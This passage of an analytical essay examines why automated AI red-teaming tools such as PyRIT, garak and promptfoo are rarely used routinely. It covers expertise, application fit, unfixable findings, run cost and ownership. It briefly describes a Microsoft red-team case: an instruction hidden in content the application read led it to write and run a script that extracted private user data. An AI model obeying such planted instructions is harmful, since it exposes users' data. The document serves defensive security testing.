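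Dheekonda and colleagues say that operators of PyRIT, garak and promptfoo write code, set parameters and read output files, then build another workflow when an attack fails. They say the operators then classify the findings, match them to published lists of risks and write the report. This description fits PyRIT, whose users also need to know which attacks suit a target and how to combine converters. It fits garak and promptfoo less well. A garak user can start a scan with one command and gets a web page that groups the results by risk, and a promptfoo user edits a settings file.

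Their better argument is that each new attack technique gives the operator one more thing to understand, and testers now have dozens to choose from. Dreadnode's own catalogue holds more than 45 attacks and 450 transforms, which are ways of rewording or encoding a prompt, so there are over 20,000 possible pairs of one attack and one transform. Dreadnode's answer is a language model agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, picks an attack, writes and runs a Python script, and summarises the result. Users no longer have to write the code, but somebody still has to judge whether the agent chose sensible attacks. Users also need access to Dreadnode's platform, although the underlying code is open source.

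Lempinen and colleagues say ART has a steep learning curve for anyone who wants to write a custom attack or test. The same learning curve hinders the researchers ART relies on to contribute code for the attacks they invent. The paper bases these claims on three earlier reviews, not on evidence from users. Its complaint about Counterfit is nearly the opposite of Dheekonda's. It says the tool's static configuration limits how well it can adapt to complex attacks. Both complaints could be right, because fixed settings are easier to learn but work poorly on an unusual target. A maker who fixes one problem can easily cause the other.

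Tool makers have already done a good deal to make the tools easier to use. Microsoft offers a graphical interface for PyRIT, called CoPyRIT, and its hosted AI Red Teaming Agent hides PyRIT almost completely. Users still need the expertise to decide what to test and whether a reply is harmful.

### What Microsoft's red team still does by hand

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Microsoft's red team, gives the fullest account of that remaining work. By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It relies heavily on PyRIT because it had too many products to probe entirely by hand.

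The team found that a language model was good enough to judge simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and it brought in specialists for several operations. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts describing people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender, generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand. It also ran conversations in which a user was in distress, where a tester has to consider how a vulnerable person would take the reply.

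Red teamers outside Microsoft describe the same limits. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* points out that an automation framework can't help users decide which failures to test for. At GRT 2, a red-teaming event, judges spent a whole weekend evaluating every submitted report by hand. In Black Hills Information Security's *Pitting AI Against AI*, a tester writes that PyRIT automates some tasks so that red teamers can concentrate on harder ones, and that it could also supply baseline measurements in CI. PyRIT also lets a person step in to edit the attack prompt and decide the final score, according to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*.

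Better tools would remove most of the programming and much of the repetition from testing, but a hospital that tests a medical chatbot would still need a clinician who can recognise a dangerous dose.

### Poor fit with the application

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) criticize AI red-teaming tools in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* for concentrating on the model and ignoring much of the software around it. Most of the team works at Carnegie Mellon University, several in its Software Engineering Institute. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) also want red teams to look beyond flaws in the model, and propose in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that they test the system throughout its development.

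Two of Microsoft's operations show what such tools can miss. In one, the red team used prompts in a less common language to find out which internal Python functions an application could call. It then hid an instruction in content the application would read, which made the application write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. People wrote these prompts by hand for that application. In the other operation, a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and an uploaded file could make the service access its internal network. Jailbreak prompts would not have found this flaw because it was not in the model.

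Sinha and colleagues base much of their criticism on a systematic review, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025), which compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on ordinary red teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting its conventional software, and none of the ordinary red-teaming papers described attacking an AI component. Adversa AI, a security vendor, adds in its summary, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks, though it elsewhere gives the share as 85 per cent.

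Six of the seven people who wrote the position paper also wrote the review, so the two are not independent. The review counts published papers, but companies publish little of their testing, and Microsoft's red team evidently does attack conventional software. The counts are good evidence that researchers neglect the surrounding system, but only indirect evidence about the people who might use garak at work.

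Testers in industry report a narrower problem: connecting the tool to their other software. In NCC Group's *Proxying PyRIT for Fun and Profit*, a consultant describes trying to route PyRIT's traffic through a proxy, a program that lets a tester see and record each request. PyRIT supported this for the system under attack but not for the locally run model he used to write the attacks. He copied the approach from one part of the code to the other and submitted the change, which the maintainers accepted. A professional tester can do this, but a product team close to a release deadline would probably give up.

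PyRIT now connects to custom web addresses and to web pages through an automated browser, and RAMPART's adapters let a test check which tools an agent called. These features solve much of the connection problem, but they don't supply the application's own rules. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that roles, memory and permissions in a PyRIT test are simulated and not enforced. If a bank's chatbot reveals an account balance, the tool can record the number, but somebody who knows the bank's authorisation rules has to write them into the test before it can check whether that customer was entitled to see the balance.

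CSET compares choosing tools to equipping a red team hired to test a bank. The team needs lockpicks to test the doors, but they are useless, and might give the team away, if the plan is to talk the staff into letting it in. A team that brings the wrong tools may leave the bank falsely confident. A product team may become falsely confident in the same way if it scans only the underlying model with garak and then ships an agent with access to customer email.

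### Findings without a fix

The product's developers fixed the FFmpeg flaw in an ordinary way, by updating the program and moving it to an isolated environment. Developers have much less to act on when a finding concerns a model's behaviour. Microsoft's red team says that after one harmful reply, it may not know how often the prompt works, why it works, which similar prompts would also work, or whether everyone would agree that the reply is harmful.

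Sinha and colleagues go further and call many of these flaws unpatchable. They see little progress against altered images that fool classifiers, which researchers have studied for more than a decade. Microsoft's red team similarly advises developers to assume that a language model given untrusted text can produce any output, and that a model given private information can reveal it.

Being unable to fully fix the problems a scan finds could plausibly discourage a team from scanning. Suppose a company rents its model from a provider, and 12 per cent of the prompt injections in a scan succeed. The company can't retrain the model, and rewording the system prompt may only reduce the figure to 8 per cent. A manager might reasonably doubt that another scan would be useful.

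The best reply is that security staff already live with flaws they can't remove. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and is inherently insecure but too entrenched to replace. For such flaws, the industry patches against specific attacks, adds safeguards that make attacks harder and puts several layers of defence around the weak part. The company in the example could do the same. If its assistant can't send email to an outside address without the user's approval, a successful injection does far less damage, whatever the attack success rate.

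Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 language models. It expects developers to largely contain prompt injection without eliminating it, as they have done with buffer overflows. That forecast is hard to check, but a team can use the tools to check each new safeguard, as Brokman and colleagues did with NeMo Guardrails.

There seems to be no published case of a team dropping one of these tools because its findings had no fix. The explanation is still plausible, especially as a reason not to let a test block a release, since a check that nobody knows how to pass is useless. Better tools could help by linking each finding to a safeguard outside the model, but they can't make the model immune to attack. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and its product teams have the staff and budget to deal with them. A firm that downloads PyRIT gets the software without this division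 of labour.

### Maintenance, run time and cost

According to Sinha and colleagues, most AI red-teaming tools are research code, and their makers often neither maintain them regularly nor design them for production scale. Sinha and colleagues contrast these tools with Metasploit and Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with a large collection of security tools, because testers can combine the tools in either one. They recommend AI red-teaming tools that work with those existing programs and record their steps so that others can repeat them.

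The criticism of maintenance is true of the older attack libraries, of which only 5 of 28 were active in January 2026, but not of garak, PyRIT or promptfoo, which all had new commits in November 2026. PyRIT's users are more likely to suffer from rapid change. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Azure/PyRIT issues and pull requests* lists one proposed change labelled "BREAKING", a warning that users' existing code may stop working. One user's program had failed because it called a function missing from the installed version. The consultant at NCC Group had the opposite problem, because PyRIT had accepted his proxy fix but not yet released it. He advised readers to install the development version.

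The tools can also be hard to install. garak's installation page on PyPI suggests giving it a separate Python environment because it brings many other packages with it, and the example there allows Python 3.10 to 3.12. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting*, written for people who contribute code to PyRIT, lists dependency conflicts among the common problems. In 2026 a developer asked Kali Linux to include his new tool, Promptix, and wrote that garak was much heavier to set up and had no single-command interface. The second claim is wrong, but it is informative that someone who knew the field well enough to build a tool for it believed this.

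Ecosyste.ms counted 351 open issues for garak in May 2025, which looks like a large backlog of complaints. GitHub's figure includes pull requests, though, and an old copy of the tracker in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA/garak issues and pull requests* suggests a different reading. It shows 50 separate issues, and Derczynski, who started the project, opened 36 of them, mostly as notes for future work. Two of his fellow developers opened three more. The remaining 11 came from other people:

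- four reported errors, including a crash with a model hosted on Microsoft's Azure;
- three asked about sending prompts to a particular kind of model or web address;
- four were suggestions, a question about a blog post and a correction to the documentation.

None of the 11 was about installation or cost, but this may only mean that people who can't install a program rarely write to its developers. The maintainers do seem to respond actively to issues, as garak's *LLM vulnerability scanner* claims. For example, one user reported that a string detector handled capital letters the wrong way round, and the issue was closed within three weeks.

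The maintainers worry more about cost and run time than the tracker's other users do. Derczynski asked for an estimate of the cost before each run, a count of prompts and tokens, a dry run, and a way to stop the run when it reaches a budget. The concern is understandable because a default run makes 80,000 requests or more, according to garak's guide to faster runs, and sending them one at a time often takes days and sometimes weeks.

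At five seconds per reply, 80,000 requests sent one at a time take about four and a half days. Garak recommends sending 32 requests at a time to remotely hosted models, which could shorten the run to as little as three and a half hours. In practice it takes longer, because garak finishes one probe before it starts the next. A model on the user's own machine usually can't answer requests in parallel and is more likely to crash during the run. A company that tests its own hosted chatbot has to warn its operations staff, because many dropped requests can set off alarms.

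Users can shorten a run further by asking for fewer replies to each prompt, but this makes the results less accurate. The guide assumes five replies and recommends at least two, while the installation page gives ten. Going from five to two reduces the number of requests from 80,000 to 32,000, but it also lowers the chance of catching a fault that appears one time in twenty from about 23 per cent to 10 per cent.

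Of the five explanations, this is the easiest to address with better tools. A sponsor that keeps paying engineers can deal with version conflicts and cost estimates, as NVIDIA and Microsoft have been doing. But even a well-maintained scanner will need tens of thousands of requests to run many attacks several times each, so full scans will probably remain weekly.

### No owner and little demand

Tool makers rarely mention that a company may have nobody whose job is to run the tool. One banking manager said in an interview that they had never worked on a project with the bank's security team, and few of the data scientists whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had considered testing a model against attacks.

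garak's tracker shows how much its maintainers have to assume about the customer. Derczynski proposed letting users skip tests for things a company's policy allows, and adding the company's own reference number for each system to the record of a scan. Both features would be useful to a security department. Both also assume that the company has written a policy and keeps a list of its AI systems, and that somebody reads the results.

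There is demand for testing. Forrester, an analyst firm, writes in *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* that customers want safety reports and regulators want governance. It quotes prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system. Forrester sells advice on such purchases, so it has reason to present demand as strong. A garak scan cost Erez and colleagues about $15 in model calls, so a company that pays $25,000 for something similar is mostly paying for a person to choose the tests, interpret the results and sign the report.

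Some of that demand may be for appearances. Feffer and Sinha (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A firm that mainly wants to tell customers it has red-teamed its product can do so after one exercise and has no reason to run PyRIT on every release.

Better tools alone would not make anyone responsible for security testing. A cloud platform could partly avoid this problem by running a scan whenever a customer deploys a model. The customer would get a result without having to request it, but someone would still have to act on it.

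### Comparing the explanations

The obstacles probably matter at different points on the five-level scale of use. A shortage of expertise stops people from trying a tool, while the lack of a fix for a finding matters most when someone proposes letting the tool block a release.

| Explanation | Where it matters most | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Would better tools alone remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
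| Too much expertise | trying the tool | a Counterfit author's criticism; skill shortages in surveys | one-command and graphical versions exist | the coding, but not the judgement |
| Poor fit with the application | repeated use on a real product | chained attacks at Microsoft; testers' own patches | custom targets and adapters exist | the connection, but not the application's rules |
| Findings without a fix | blocking a release | prompt injection can only be reduced | safeguards around the model work; no known case of a team giving up | no |
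| Poor maintenance and long runs | running at every release | inactive libraries; 80,000 requests per scan | garak, PyRIT and promptfoo are active | largely, while a sponsor pays |
| No owner or little demand | everything beyond a trial | separate security and data science teams | companies pay for outside testing | no |

Since Counterfit appeared in 2021, tool makers have worked most on reducing the expertise the tools require, connecting them to other systems and maintaining them. Routine use should have grown a great deal if these were the main obstacles. If the main obstacle is instead that no one is responsible for the testing, a better interface will mostly lead more people to try the tools. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, because surveys haven't asked about the tools by name.

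A company with several hundred product teams could run a randomised trial to test whether more support keeps teams using a security testing tool. One group would get a tool such as garak, a second would also get an engineer to connect it, and a third would get the tool, an engineer and a named person who must respond to each report. After six months, the company would count the teams in each group that still ran the tool. With about 80 teams in each group, it would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a difference if 20 per cent of teams still ran the tool in one group and 40 per cent did in another.
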